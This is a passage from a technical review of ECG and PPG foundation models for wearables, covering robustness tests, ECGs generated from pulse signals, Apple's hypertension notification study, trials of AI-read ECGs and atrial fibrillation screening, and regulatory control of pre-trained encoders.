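| Sensitivity, 12-second displacement | 40% | 63% |
| Flagged as uncertain, clean signal | 3% | 7% |
| Flagged as uncertain, 12-second displacement | 6% | 34% |

The raw-signal network missed most cases and flagged almost none of its answers as doubtful. Discarding the flagged answers removed 6 to 12% of its false positives, depending on the artefact, compared with 36 to 64% for the other detector. Requiring a 99% guarantee did not help either, because the raw-signal network then listed both labels for 78% of clean signals and never gave "no atrial fibrillation" as its only answer. A confidence check can't replace a separate quality check, at least for a network like this one.

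### Motion, missing leads and altered inputs

A robustness test changes one property of the input while keeping the model fixed. To test robustness to motion, Geenjaar and colleagues sorted recordings of daily activities by the energy of the wearer's movement and measured the heart rate error of four PPG foundation models with frozen weights.

| Mean absolute error (beats/min) | Low movement, about 6,000 windows | Medium to high, about 58,000 | Very high, 789 |
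|---|---|---|---|
| Geenjaar and colleagues' model | 4.1 | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| Pulse-PPG | 5.8 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| PaPaGei-P | 7.9 | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| PaPaGei-S | 9.4 | 15.7 | 19.8 |

The models ranked in the same order at every level of movement, but even the best model's error doubled between low and ordinary movement. Abstaining during very high movement would barely help, lowering that model's average error from 7.8 to 7.7 beats per minute. Answering only during low movement would lower it to 4.1, but coverage would fall to about 9%.

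Missing leads reduce performance more. Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer...*, fine-tuned seven published ECG foundation models on 12-lead recordings and then tested them with one or two leads. Six of the seven can only run if zeros replace the absent leads. The average AUROC was 0.86 to 0.90 with all leads and fell by 0.12 to 0.35 with one or two. It was 0.41 to 0.81 on recordings from a handheld device and 0.48 to 0.70 on recordings from an adhesive patch. The patch lead matches none of the standard twelve, so the tester has to choose which of the model's inputs to use for it. ECGFounder's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 depending on that choice.

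Cut-offs failed even more severely. The researchers chose cut-offs that gave 90% specificity for atrial fibrillation on 12-lead data and applied them to the handheld recordings. Four models flagged almost everyone (specificity at most 6.2%), and the other three found at most 11% of cases. Coppola and colleagues' own model, RELAY, processes only the leads present. It had the best AUROC on both devices (0.88 and 0.82), but its specificity on the handheld device was only 41% with the transferred cut-off.

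These results come from models that had not been adapted. In a 2021 competition that Coppola and colleagues cite, developers trained their models in advance for the smaller set of leads, and scores changed by less than 2% between twelve leads and two. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on corrupted and incomplete ECGs, and it ranked first or second under the conditions they tested on a public 12-lead dataset. A maker of a one-lead device should therefore train its model for that lead and set the cut-off on recordings from the device.

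The type of noise can change which model performs best. *TRACE* (2026) compares ECG classifiers on signals with random noise, slow baseline drift or two missing leads. On one dataset, TRACE outperformed models trained in the same way when the signals were clean, had random noise or were missing leads. Under drift, its F1 was 52, while two self-supervised models stayed above 56. The testers added the disturbances after preprocessing, so the results describe the network alone. A product test should add them before the filter, because filtering may remove the drift or make it worse.

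If software assumes the wrong sampling rate, it can give a confident but wrong result from a perfect recording. For example, if it treats 250 values per second as 500, a heart rate of 75 appears as 150. Converting a signal to another rate can also affect results, even when done correctly. *BenchECG and xECG* converts signals to a lower rate and cites evidence that this does not reduce accuracy, but the DeepECG study found that two other models did better at 500 values per second. Developers should convert the same recordings to every rate the product accepts and count how many results change.

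Someone could also alter an ECG deliberately. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, searched for a single pattern that would fool an ECG classifier when added to anyone's recording. Changes of about 10 microvolts were too small to work, but a smoother pattern that resembled natural variation succeeded 82% of the time on the network it was designed for and 58% on a different one. The targets were ordinary classifiers, but an attacker could use a foundation model's public weights in the same way to prepare an attack on products built from it.

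### How a repaired signal can lose or invent an abnormality

Models trained to predict missing signal can also clean a noisy recording, fill a gap or produce an ECG from PPG. Their output combines information from the patient's recording with patterns common in the training data, and it follows those patterns where the recording does not determine the signal.

Suppose that, of every 100 people in the training data with a regular pulse of 150 beats per minute, 95 had an ordinary fast rhythm with P waves and 5 had atrial flutter, and that their PPGs look the same. A network trained on squared error minimizes its error by generating the average of the 100 ECGs, which has P waves at nearly full height. A network trained to produce realistic samples generates the ordinary rhythm about 95 times in 100. Nearly every patient with flutter therefore gets an ECG with P waves, and the sampling network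 also gives about 5% of the people in ordinary rhythm an ECG that shows flutter they don't have.

Noise can cause the same kind of error. If movement disrupts the pulse signal, the network may generate a clean-looking ECG with irregular beats, and the reader will not see the noise that would have raised doubts.

The choice of "clean" training examples can build this bias into a denoiser. *Robust Photoplethysmography Signal Denoising via Mamba Networks* (2025) accepts a six-second PPG segment as a clean target only if its heart rate is between 40 and 150 beats per minute and its RMSSD, the measure of beat-to-beat irregularity, is below 100 milliseconds. The earlier example of atrial fibrillation had an RMSSD of 212 milliseconds, so the denoiser would see few signals like it and would learn that clean pulses are regular.

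Chen and colleagues hid random one-second patches of PPG and had GPT-PPG fill them in. With less than 40% of the signal hidden, the average error stayed under 0.1 on a signal scaled from 0 to 1. This error measures how closely the filled-in waveform matches the original. A filled gap could look convincing and still replace a pause or a burst of arrhythmia with ordinary beats, and only testing diagnoses made from the filled-in signal would reveal this.

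In *PPG2ECG*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that earlier methods for generating an ECG from PPG easily produce physically impossible delays between heartbeat and pulse. They train their own network with a simulator that links the two signals. A simulator can make the delay plausible, but it adds no information about the patient.

### Diagnosis on generated ECGs

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *PPGFlowECG*, tested whether generated ECGs resemble real ones and whether they are useful for diagnosis. Their network turns ten seconds of PPG into one ECG lead. A classifier that read the generated ECGs for six groups of heart and artery disease had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for PaPaGei on the PPG. The AUROC for atrial fibrillation and flutter was 0.71, which is still weak for a clinical decision.

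On a separate set of 35 patients, a classifier applied to the generated ECGs detected atrial fibrillation with an accuracy of 82% and an F1 of 0.87. PaPaGei's F1 was 0.75. Given the classifier's accuracy and F1, at least 60% of the test segments must have shown atrial fibrillation, so flagging every segment would have given an F1 of about 0.75, the same as PaPaGei's.

Five cardiologists tried to tell 50 generated ECGs from 50 real ones. Most did no better than chance, and one was right 65% of the time. The generated ECGs look real, which makes their errors harder to catch. The same cardiologists also looked for atrial fibrillation in 100 segments, half of which showed it.

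| What the cardiologists saw | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG alone | 68% | 85% | 81% |
| PPG with the generated ECG | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| PPG with the real ECG | 88% | 93% | 89% |

The cardiologists could skip segments, and the percentages cover only those they judged. If they had judged all 100, the accuracy for PPG alone would be midway between its sensitivity and specificity, at 76.5%. The reported accuracy was 81%, which suggests that they skipped more segments with atrial fibrillation than without. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how many segments they judged under each condition.

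A generated ECG contains nothing about the patient that was not in the PPG, but there is a reasonable case for using one. Fang and colleagues argue that PPG runs in the background for months, whereas a real ECG needs dedicated equipment or the wearer's cooperation. Cardiologists also read ECGs every day and PPGs rarely, and the rise in sensitivity from 68% to 92% suggests that the familiar format helps them. A line of text such as "irregular pulse, atrial fibrillation likely, record an ECG" might help as much without implying that a sensor had recorded P waves. Atrial fibrillation is also the favourable case, because the irregularity is visible in the pulse. A heart attack can change the ST segment without changing the pulse in any specific way, and Fang and colleagues scaled every signal, so the generated ECG has no true voltages for measuring that change.

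### Testing with paired recordings

A fair test uses PPG and ECG recorded at the same time from people with known arrhythmias, none of whom contributed to training.

| Rhythm on the real ECG | What the PPG shows | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Irregular pulse | Regular beats with P waves |
| Flutter with a regular pulse | Regular pulse | P waves in place of flutter waves |
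| Premature ventricular beat | Weak or late pulse | Beat missing, or drawn with a narrow QRS |
| Atrial impulse that fails to cross | Missing pulse | Normal beat drawn in the gap |
| Normal rhythm while moving | Disturbed pulse | Arrhythmia absent from the real ECG |

Cardiologists who haven't seen the generated signals should label the real ECGs. Other cardiologists should then read each PPG under four conditions (alone, with the generated ECG, with a text result, and with the real ECG), in sessions far enough apart that they don't remember the cases. The developer should report erased and invented abnormalities separately for each rhythm and count skipped recordings as unanswered. Even if the test finds no errors in 60 people with a given rhythm, the true error rate could be about 5%.

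If a generator starts from random noise, as Fang and colleagues' does, the developer can also run the same PPG through it 20 times and compare the ECGs. If P waves appear in some of the ECGs but not in others, the PPG did not determine them. Agreement across the runs is weaker evidence that it did, because the network may produce the same pattern regardless of the PPG.

To test a denoiser, the developer adds recorded movement noise to clean PPG from people with arrhythmias, then runs the rhythm detector on the clean and noisy versions before and after denoising. The denoiser is worth using if it improves detection on the noisy version. It should not lower sensitivity on the clean version.

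### Showing generated signal to a clinician

A denoised PPG is acceptable for displaying the pulse rate if the test supports that use and the original trace is available beside it. Software should leave gaps blank on a monitor, or shade any filled section, and exclude those sections from arrhythmia counts and durations. A generated ECG may serve as a prompt to record a real one for the rhythms on which it has passed the paired test. No one should use it to diagnose a heart attack or a conduction fault, or to start or stop a drug.

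An ECG trace generated from PPG should be labelled on the trace itself, because a notice elsewhere on the screen is lost when someone prints or exports the image. The label could read "Estimated from pulse sensor, not an ECG", and the trace could be drawn in a different colour from real leads, without a millivolt grid. Written explanations should also avoid presenting PPG as an ECG. *Cardiologent* (2026), which describes an AI system for assessing arrhythmias, uses a grading scheme that gives an explanation at most 2 of 4 points for faithfulness if it claims to see P waves or QRS complexes in PPG. The scheme also rewards explanations that say when an ECG is needed.

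A generated ECG file also needs a marker that software can read, and it should be stored apart from real ECGs. Otherwise another program may analyse it as a real recording, or a developer may later train a new model on it.

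## Measuring the effect on patients

A model can pass its accuracy tests without improving patients' health, because wearers may ignore its notifications or the people it identifies may not benefit from treatment. The Apple Watch hypertension notification, which the FDA cleared in September 2025, uses a pre-trained PPG model that can be traced from its training data to its likely effect on a whole population.

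### Apple's hypertension notification

The watch records 60 seconds of PPG about every two hours and uses its accelerometer to keep only recordings made while the wearer kept still. A deep network turns each recording into features. Apple (2025) pre-trained this network by self-supervision, without blood pressure data. According to Innolitics's copy of the FDA record, the training signals came from over 86,000 people. Linear models use the features to score each recording for the risk of hypertension. Apple fitted and tested these models on watch data and home cuff readings from over 9,800 people. The software discards scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average exceeds a fixed threshold. The 30-day windows do not overlap, so a wearer gets at most one notification per window.

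Apple's paper does not specify the pre-training objective, but Apple's earlier published method pairs segments from the same person, which would suit a product that only has to tell people apart. Averaging over a month cannot remove the effect of anything constant about the wearer, such as arteries that are stiff for the person's age.

To test the locked software, Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. Some came from the general population and others had risk factors or past high readings. For 30 days they wore the watch at least 12 hours a day and measured their blood pressure twice a day with an arm cuff. Apple had enough data to analyse 1,863 of them.

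| Average home pressure (mmHg) | People | Notified | Share notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated: 120 to 129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension: 130 to 134, or 80 to 84 | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension: 135 or more, or 85 or more | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

Sensitivity was 41.2% (241 of 585; 95% confidence interval 37.2 to 45.3%), and specificity was 92.3% (1,179 of 1,278; 90.6 to 93.7%). Lin (2026), in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, gives the number detected as 214 of 585. That would be 36.6%, not the 41.2% reported in the same sentence, so 214 is probably a typo for 241.

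The share of people notified rises steadily with blood pressure, so the notifications' sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold used to define hypertension. European guidelines define it as home readings of 135/85 mmHg or more. By that definition, the same notifications have a sensitivity of 53.7% and a specificity of 88%. The feature exceeded the performance goals Apple set in advance, but Apple's paper does not give those goals, so readers can't judge how demanding they were.

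### Who was left out, and who is missed

The analysis excluded 366 people because they had too little watch or cuff data or major protocol violations. Going by the percentages in Apple's tables, it lost about a third of the participants with the two darkest skin types, compared with about one in seven of the rest. Apple does not break down the reasons, so these participants may have skipped cuff readings, or the sensor may have failed to get a usable pulse. Which explanation is right matters because the software sends no notification when it has too little data, and the wearer cannot tell this apart from a month with no signs of hypertension.

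One of Apple's percentages must also be wrong. Apple reports that women made up 43.1% of the people enrolled and 54.5% of those analysed, which would mean that it analysed more women (1,015) than it enrolled (about 961).

Apple compared subgroups after adjusting for age, sex, body mass index (BMI), race and blood pressure. Sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people (interval 0.55 to 0.85), and in people with a BMI of 30 or less it was 0.67 times that in people with a higher BMI (0.55 to 0.81). Specificity was 9% higher in the younger group and 6% higher in the lower-BMI group. Older and heavier wearers get more notifications, both true and false. Apple suggests that these wearers may have more advanced disease. A model whose features partly encode age and body size would produce the same pattern, and Apple's paper does not compare its model with a score built from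 age and BMI alone.

Apple reports no clinically meaningful difference by sex, race or skin tone after adjustment, but the study was too small to support this for some groups. Sensitivity in non-Asian participants was 1.42 times that in Asian participants, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.35. That interval is consistent with equal sensitivity, but also with sensitivity less than half as high in Asian participants. The ratio for lighter compared with darker skin was 1.11 (0.84 to 1.47). Adjustment also removes differences that wearers will experience. The Asian participants were leaner than the others and on average eight years younger, and the feature finds fewer cases in younger and leaner people of any race.

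False notifications recurred in the same people, as expected if the errors come from the wearer's arteries. Apple followed 187 people without hypertension through six 30-day windows over two years, and 86.4% of them never received a false notification (80.2 to 92.5%). If the 7.7% error rate had applied independently in every window, only 62% would have received none. Most of those wrongly notified were notified in the first month. Someone who keeps the feature on for two years goes through about 24 windows, so the share who eventually receive a false notification may be higher than the study found.

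### What a notification tells the wearer

With the study's sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 wearers would get the following results at three levels of undiagnosed hypertension.

| Wearers with hypertension | True notifications | False notifications | Cases missed | Notifications that are true | Chance of hypertension without a notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 69 | 59 | 37% | 7% |
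| 20% | 82 | 62 | 118 | 57% | 14% |
| 45% | 185 | 42 | 265 | 81% | 34% |

FDA's record gives a positive predictive value of 70.9% for Apple's hypertension alerts, in a study where 31.4% of participants had hypertension. Apple had recruited some participants because they were at risk, so the value might be lower among ordinary users. A research letter in *JAMA*, published by Jordana Cohen and colleagues on 9 February 2026, suggests it would be only slightly lower. They applied Apple's accuracy figures to adults in a national US survey who were eligible for the feature and unaware of having hypertension. By their estimate, MedTech Dive reports, about 69% of people who received an alert would have hypertension, as would about 21% of those who did not.

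The probability of hypertension with or without a smartwatch notification differs widely between groups. University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* reports that a notification raises the probability from 14% to 47% in adults under 30, and from 45% to 81% in those aged 60 or over. Without a notification, it falls to 10% in the younger group and 34% in the older group. Among non-Hispanic Black adults, it falls only from 36% to 26% without a notification.

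These figures are calculated, because the researchers did not follow anyone who received a notification. They also assume the same accuracy at every age, which Apple's subgroup results contradict, though the resulting error is probably modest. If sensitivity were 37% under 60 and 54% above, and specificity 94% and 86%, in line with Apple's ratios, the predictive value would be about 50% instead of 47% in the under-30s, and 76% instead of 81% in the over-60s.

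### False reassurance and the case for a passive alert

A wearer who gets no alert may skip the cuff check that would have found their hypertension. The *JAMA* letter describes this as the main danger. US guidelines recommend a blood pressure check every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without risk factors. A January 2026 editorial in *Hypertension*, as quoted by the blog Live in the Future, called the feature's performance "not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening".

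Apple responds that the feature is not a screening test. It runs in the background on a device people already wear, and about half of the adults with hypertension worldwide do not know they have it. For someone with hypertension who never checks their blood pressure, a 41% chance of being notified is an improvement. Apple chose the threshold to keep false notifications low, and it tells users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will be notified. Adam Bress, the senior author of the *JAMA* letter, also thinks the feature would be beneficial if it led people to get a proper cuff measurement.

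Both positions depend on how many wearers change their behaviour, which Apple's study could not measure. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 wearers have undiagnosed hypertension, of whom 82 get a notification and 118 do not. Of the 200, 40% would have had a cuff check this year anyway, and a notification raises this to 70%.

Extra cases found: 82 × (0.70 − 0.40) ≈ 25

Checks the others would have had anyway: 118 × 0.40 ≈ 47

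The feature finds more cases than it causes to be missed unless more than half of those 47 people skip their check because they received no notification. Suppose instead that 70% would have been checked anyway and a notification raises this to 90%. The gain falls to 16 cases and the number of planned checks rises to 83, so the feature does net harm once a fifth of those checks are skipped. A low-sensitivity alert therefore benefits people who rarely see a doctor more than people who already have their blood pressure measured every year.

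Apple's participants took cuff readings twice a day on instruction, so their behaviour doesn't show what wearers would do on their own, whether or not they received an alert. A randomised trial could switch the feature on for half of a group of watch owners and off for the rest. A year later, the researchers would compare cuff checks, confirmed diagnoses and average blood pressure between the groups. They would have to include the wearers who received no alert, since any harm from reassurance would occur among them.

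### Trials of AI-read ECGs

Randomised trials of this kind exist for ECG models. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021) reports the EAGLE trial, in which the Mayo Clinic randomised 120 primary care teams. The trial covered 22,641 adults who had a routine ECG and no history of heart failure. Half the teams saw a neural network's estimate of whether each patient's heart was pumping weakly. Randomising whole teams prevents a clinician from seeing the estimates for some patients and then treating control patients differently because of what they learned.

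In the EAGLE trial, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction within 90 days in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the network's result and in 1.6% of the others (odds ratio 1.32, interval 1.01 to 1.61), or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The network flagged 6% of patients. Of these, 49.6% had a heart ultrasound when their team saw the flag and 38.1% when it did not, while the overall use of ultrasound hardly changed. Half of the flagged patients whose teams saw the result still had no ultrasound within 90 days, so follow-up probably limited the benefit more than the network's accuracy did. EAGLE counted diagnoses and was not designed to show whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

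*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Taiwanese trial of an alert that warned hospital doctors when a patient's ECG suggested a high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The effect was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90), who received more intensive care when doctors saw the alert.

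If the result holds, the alert prevents about one death for every 140 patients, a large benefit for a test that costs almost nothing. But the confidence interval nearly reaches 1. The effect also depends on what the hospital can offer, because an alert for a high risk of death does not indicate a particular treatment. A hospital with no spare intensive care beds might see no benefit. The trial should be repeated in another health system before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

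*Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which a network that detected major heart attacks on the ECG shortened the time until doctors reopened the blocked artery. The review ranks heart attack triage and screening for low ejection fraction as the most advanced uses, and places the prediction of hidden or future atrial fibrillation among those still being validated. The ranking is a judgement, because the review did not formally assess bias and one author screened the studies.

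The best-known study of predicting atrial fibrillation is by Noseworthy and colleagues. As Pantelidis and colleagues describe it, the researchers ran a network on the stored ECGs of more than 669,000 patients. They then enrolled 1,003 older adults at raised risk of stroke, with no known atrial fibrillation, and offered each up to 30 days of patch monitoring. Monitoring found atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of those the network had rated high-risk and 1.6% of those it had rated low-risk. That is about one case for every 13 people monitored in the high-risk group and one for every 63 in the low-risk group.

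That comparison shows that the network can choose whom to monitor. To measure the effect of monitoring itself, the researchers compared high-risk participants with matched patients under usual care. After about ten months, 10.6% of the monitored group and 3.6% of the usual-care group had a diagnosis. Nobody was randomised, and people who agree to wear a patch for a month may also see doctors more often. The study did not count strokes or deaths. The published comparison also does not show whether choosing the oldest patients would have found as many cases, which matters because age accounts for much of these networks' performance.

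None of these ECG studies tested a foundation model. Their networks learned from labels for a single task, so the trials show what an alert can achieve in a clinic but provide no evidence for pre-training. The Apple notification is the closest of these products to the foundation model approach, but its evidence concerns accuracy rather than the effect on patients. A maker replacing the EAGLE network with a foundation model could run both on the same stored ECGs. If the new model flags nearly the same patients, the trial result plausibly carries over. If it flags different patients, it needs a new trial, even if its AUROC is higher, because the newly flagged patients may have milder disease.

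### Whether finding atrial fibrillation prevents strokes

Atrial fibrillation has the most evidence on patient outcomes of any condition that wearables screen for. The usual reasoning is that atrial fibrillation causes strokes and blood thinners prevent many of them, so earlier detection must help. Four randomised trials test that reasoning with increasingly convenient monitors.

| Trial | People and monitoring | Atrial fibrillation found | Outcome, screened vs control |
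|---|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP | Swedes aged 75 or 76; brief ECGs for two weeks | New diagnosis in 3.0% of those screened | Stroke, death or serious bleeding: 31.9% vs 33.0% |
| LOOP | 6,004 people; recorder implanted under the skin | 31.8% vs 12.2% | Stroke or other embolism: 4.5% vs 5.6% |
| AMALFI | 5,040 older people; ECG patch sent by post | Modest increase | Stroke: 2.7% vs 2.5% |
| EQUAL | 437 people aged 65 or over; Apple Watch for six months | Increase, many cases without symptoms | Major cardiovascular events: 0.9% vs 0.9% |

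STROKESTOP is the only one of these trials to show a statistically significant benefit, and the benefit is small. In 2021, Svennberg, Friberg and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 0.96 (0.92 to 1.00) after about seven years. Only about half of those invited took part, a common problem that *Population reach and participation rate in opportunistic vs. systematic atrial fibrillation screening* describes. Because the trial compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, low participation diluted any effect.

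The LOOP figures come from *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults*, a 2026 review of randomised trials. For every 100 people given a recorder, about 20 more were diagnosed and 17 more started a blood thinner, which raises the risk of bleeding. About one fewer had a stroke or embolism, a difference that could be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05).

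Short episodes are the most likely explanation for the gap between diagnoses and strokes. According to the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025), 55% of the patients diagnosed by patch had atrial fibrillation for less than a tenth of the recording. The trials that established blood thinners as a treatment mostly enrolled people diagnosed in ordinary care, so the drugs may do less for someone with a few minutes of arrhythmia a week. *Risk-Guided Screening for Atrial Fibrillation Using Electronic Health Records* (2026) suggests that STROKESTOP may have succeeded because brief ECGs miss short episodes.

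A more sensitive PPG model could make screening worse if the diagnoses it adds do not lead to fewer strokes. A foundation model that reduces false notifications in people with premature beats has a clearer benefit than one that finds shorter episodes of atrial fibrillation. Home ECG monitors produce many false alarms. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* followed 3,820 people with hypertension in Japan who used a home ECG monitor for three months. Of these, 1,700 received at least one "possible AF" notice, and doctors who read the tracings confirmed atrial fibrillation in 220 of the 1,700 (13%).

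Most of these trials were also too small to measure an effect on strokes. If 2.5% of the control group have a stroke, as in AMALFI, a trial needs about 14,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.0%. AMALFI had about 2,500 per group. In EQUAL, whose design the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) summarises, 0.9% is about two people in each group. EQUAL is good evidence that a watch finds more atrial fibrillation in high-risk people than usual care does, but it doesn't show whether the watch affects the number of strokes.

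Heartline is large enough to provide stronger evidence. According to *The Heartline Experience*, it randomised 34,244 people aged 65 or over, three to one, to an Apple Watch programme or no watch. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reported that results were expected at a cardiology meeting in March 2026, but in October Stump and colleagues still described the study as unpublished. They knew of no published trial that had tested whether smartwatch detection of AF reduces strokes and other clots. Another trial, SAFER, is randomising 82,000 people aged 70 or over to ECG screening or routine care.

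Guideline writers have drawn different conclusions from the same trials. The European Society of Cardiology supports ECG screening from the age of 75, or from 65 for people with other risk factors. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not support it, because there is no convincing evidence that screening improves outcomes. The *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines* (2026) recommend targeted screening of older people but note that no randomised evidence shows that a single check improves outcomes. The European position rests mainly on a plausible chain of reasoning and the STROKESTOP trial. These are enough to justify offering an ECG to a 75-year-old, but they do not support a watchmaker's claim that its product prevents strokes.

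New trials still measure diagnosis. UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announces a trial in people with high blood pressure, which will compare a home blood pressure monitor that detects atrial fibrillation with an ordinary one. The goal is to shorten the time to diagnosis.

### Which study each claim needs

The study has to match what the maker says the product achieves, so not every claim needs a trial with 28,000 people.

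| Claim | Study | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| The software identifies people with the condition | Prospective accuracy study in intended users | Sensitivity, specificity and share with no result |
| Clinicians read signals better with it | Reader study, with and without the output | Correct decisions and skipped cases |
| Patients get a diagnosis or treatment sooner | Randomised trial, by team or ward if staff would see both kinds of patient | Confirmed diagnoses, extra tests, time to treatment |
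| Patients have fewer strokes, complications or deaths | Large randomised trial | Those events, and harm from treatment |
| Staff can safely respond to fewer alarms | Randomised trial or staged introduction by ward | Missed events and response times |

An accuracy study can sometimes support a claim of benefit without a new trial. The model's positive result must lead to a standard test, and the people who test positive must resemble the patients in trials of the treatment. Hypertension notifications nearly meet these conditions. A wearer who confirms a notification with a week of cuff readings has the same disease, measured in the same way, as people in trials of blood pressure drugs. Studies still need to test whether wearers act on the notification, and whether those who receive none stop checking their blood pressure. Atrial fibrillation found by continuous monitoring does not meet the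 second condition, because the episodes may be much shorter than those in the treatment trials. An accuracy study is also not enough for the hypotension index, because its use in trials reduced low blood pressure without clearly protecting the kidneys.

Researchers have agreed on reporting guidelines for three of these stages. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It adds items to an older checklist on where the data came from, how the developers split the data, how they ran the AI test, and whether the test performs differently between groups. The older checklist already requires researchers to account for every participant who drops out of the analysis. Apple's paper would have been more useful if it had broken down the number of dropouts by skin type and reason.

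The 2022 reporting guideline DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use of a system on real patients, after a silent run and before a trial. It recommends reporting how users behaved, including how often they followed the advice, what errors occurred, and any changes to the software during the study. An early study of this kind could have shown the investigators of the 214-patient hypotension trial that anaesthetists might not follow the alerts.

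CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials to AI interventions, and SPIRIT-AI covers the trial protocols. Investigators have to report the exact software version, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, what skill users needed, how the output fed into decisions, and which errors the system made. For a product built on a foundation model, the version should identify both the pre-trained encoder and the task-specific layer, because a change to either can alter which patients get an alert.

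A trial can follow every item on the CONSORT-AI checklist and still use too weak a control, as most trials of the hypotension index did. Reviewers should therefore first check what the control group received, then use the checklist to find what the investigators left out.

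## Controlling the model after release

An accuracy study or a trial tests one version of the software. After release, the maker may replace the encoder because a better one is available or a supplier has withdrawn the old one, and new sensors or firmware may alter the signals. Any of these changes can affect which patients get an alert.

### One encoder behind several functions

Suppose a company licenses one PPG encoder and builds three separately cleared products on it: an atrial fibrillation notification, a hypertension notification and a bedside alarm for low blood pressure. If the encoder produces poor features when the pulse is weak, all three products have the same fault. Updating the encoder to improve one product also changes the input to the other two.

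A safety check built on the same encoder as the rhythm detector also gives less protection than its error rate suggests, because both can fail on the same recordings. Suppose the detector is wrong on 10% of weak-pulse recordings, and a quality check fails to reject 10% of them. If the two failures were independent, 1% of these recordings would give the wearer a wrong answer. If both come from the same flaw in the encoder's features, up to 10% could. A check that uses the accelerometer or the raw waveform instead avoids this shared flaw.

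ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider both the probability and the severity of harm. The same flaw can pose very different risks in different products. A missed arrhythmia on a watch may delay a diagnosis by months, while a missed drop in blood pressure in intensive care can kill within minutes. The manufacturer therefore has to assess the encoder's known weaknesses separately for each function.

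### What the device maker should hold

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for generally available software that was not developed for the device, and for software without adequate development records. A PPG encoder downloaded from a university's website fits this description. The device maker has to specify what it needs the encoder to do, identify the exact version, review published faults that could lead to harm, and assess each new version before adopting it.

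| What to hold | Contents | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version lock | The weights, preprocessing code and supporting software, each with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) | A silent change in output |
| Training data description | Datasets, numbers of people, sensors, body sites, and patient lists where possible | Test patients who were also in the pre-training data |
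| Licence | Rights to commercial medical use and to keep using the locked version | Replacing the encoder at short notice |
| Known failures | Results by movement, rhythm, perfusion and skin tone | Using the encoder where it is already known to fail |
| Tests for each function | Results for the complete product, repeated for each encoder version | Treating one function's success as evidence for another |
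| Supplier agreement | Advance notice of changes, and reports of faults found by other customers | Learning of a fault only from patients |

An academic encoder usually comes with a paper but no list of faults, so the device maker has to compile one. For Pulse-PPG, the list could start with its heart rate error, which more than doubled from low to very high movement in the comparison by Geenjaar and colleagues.

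The device maker can also store a few hundred recordings and run them through the released software every day. If an output changes without an approved update, something in the software has changed. This check is especially useful when the encoder runs on a supplier's server, where the maker can't inspect the weights.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, asks makers to name the dataset used for pre-training and explain how they obtained the model. It also asks for enough detail for a competent practitioner to produce an equivalent model. A maker who licenses a closed encoder may be unable to provide this detail.

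FDA returned to the problem in August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports FDA's position that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever built the foundation model. FDA also suggested voluntary master files, through which a model's developer would give the agency information that device makers could cite without necessarily seeing it. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), such a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates.

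A master file would help FDA's reviewers more than it would help a hospital, but it can't replace tests of each function, because a description of the training data doesn't show how often a watch sends false notifications. The paper may not apply to most products built on PPG encoders. An atrial fibrillation detector, for example, outputs a category, even if its encoder learned by predicting the next part of the signal. The paper would more clearly apply to software that draws an ECG from PPG.

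### A change plan for a new encoder

In the United States, a device change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to FDA. However, if FDA has reviewed a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the maker can make the changes described in the plan without another submission. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes to market.

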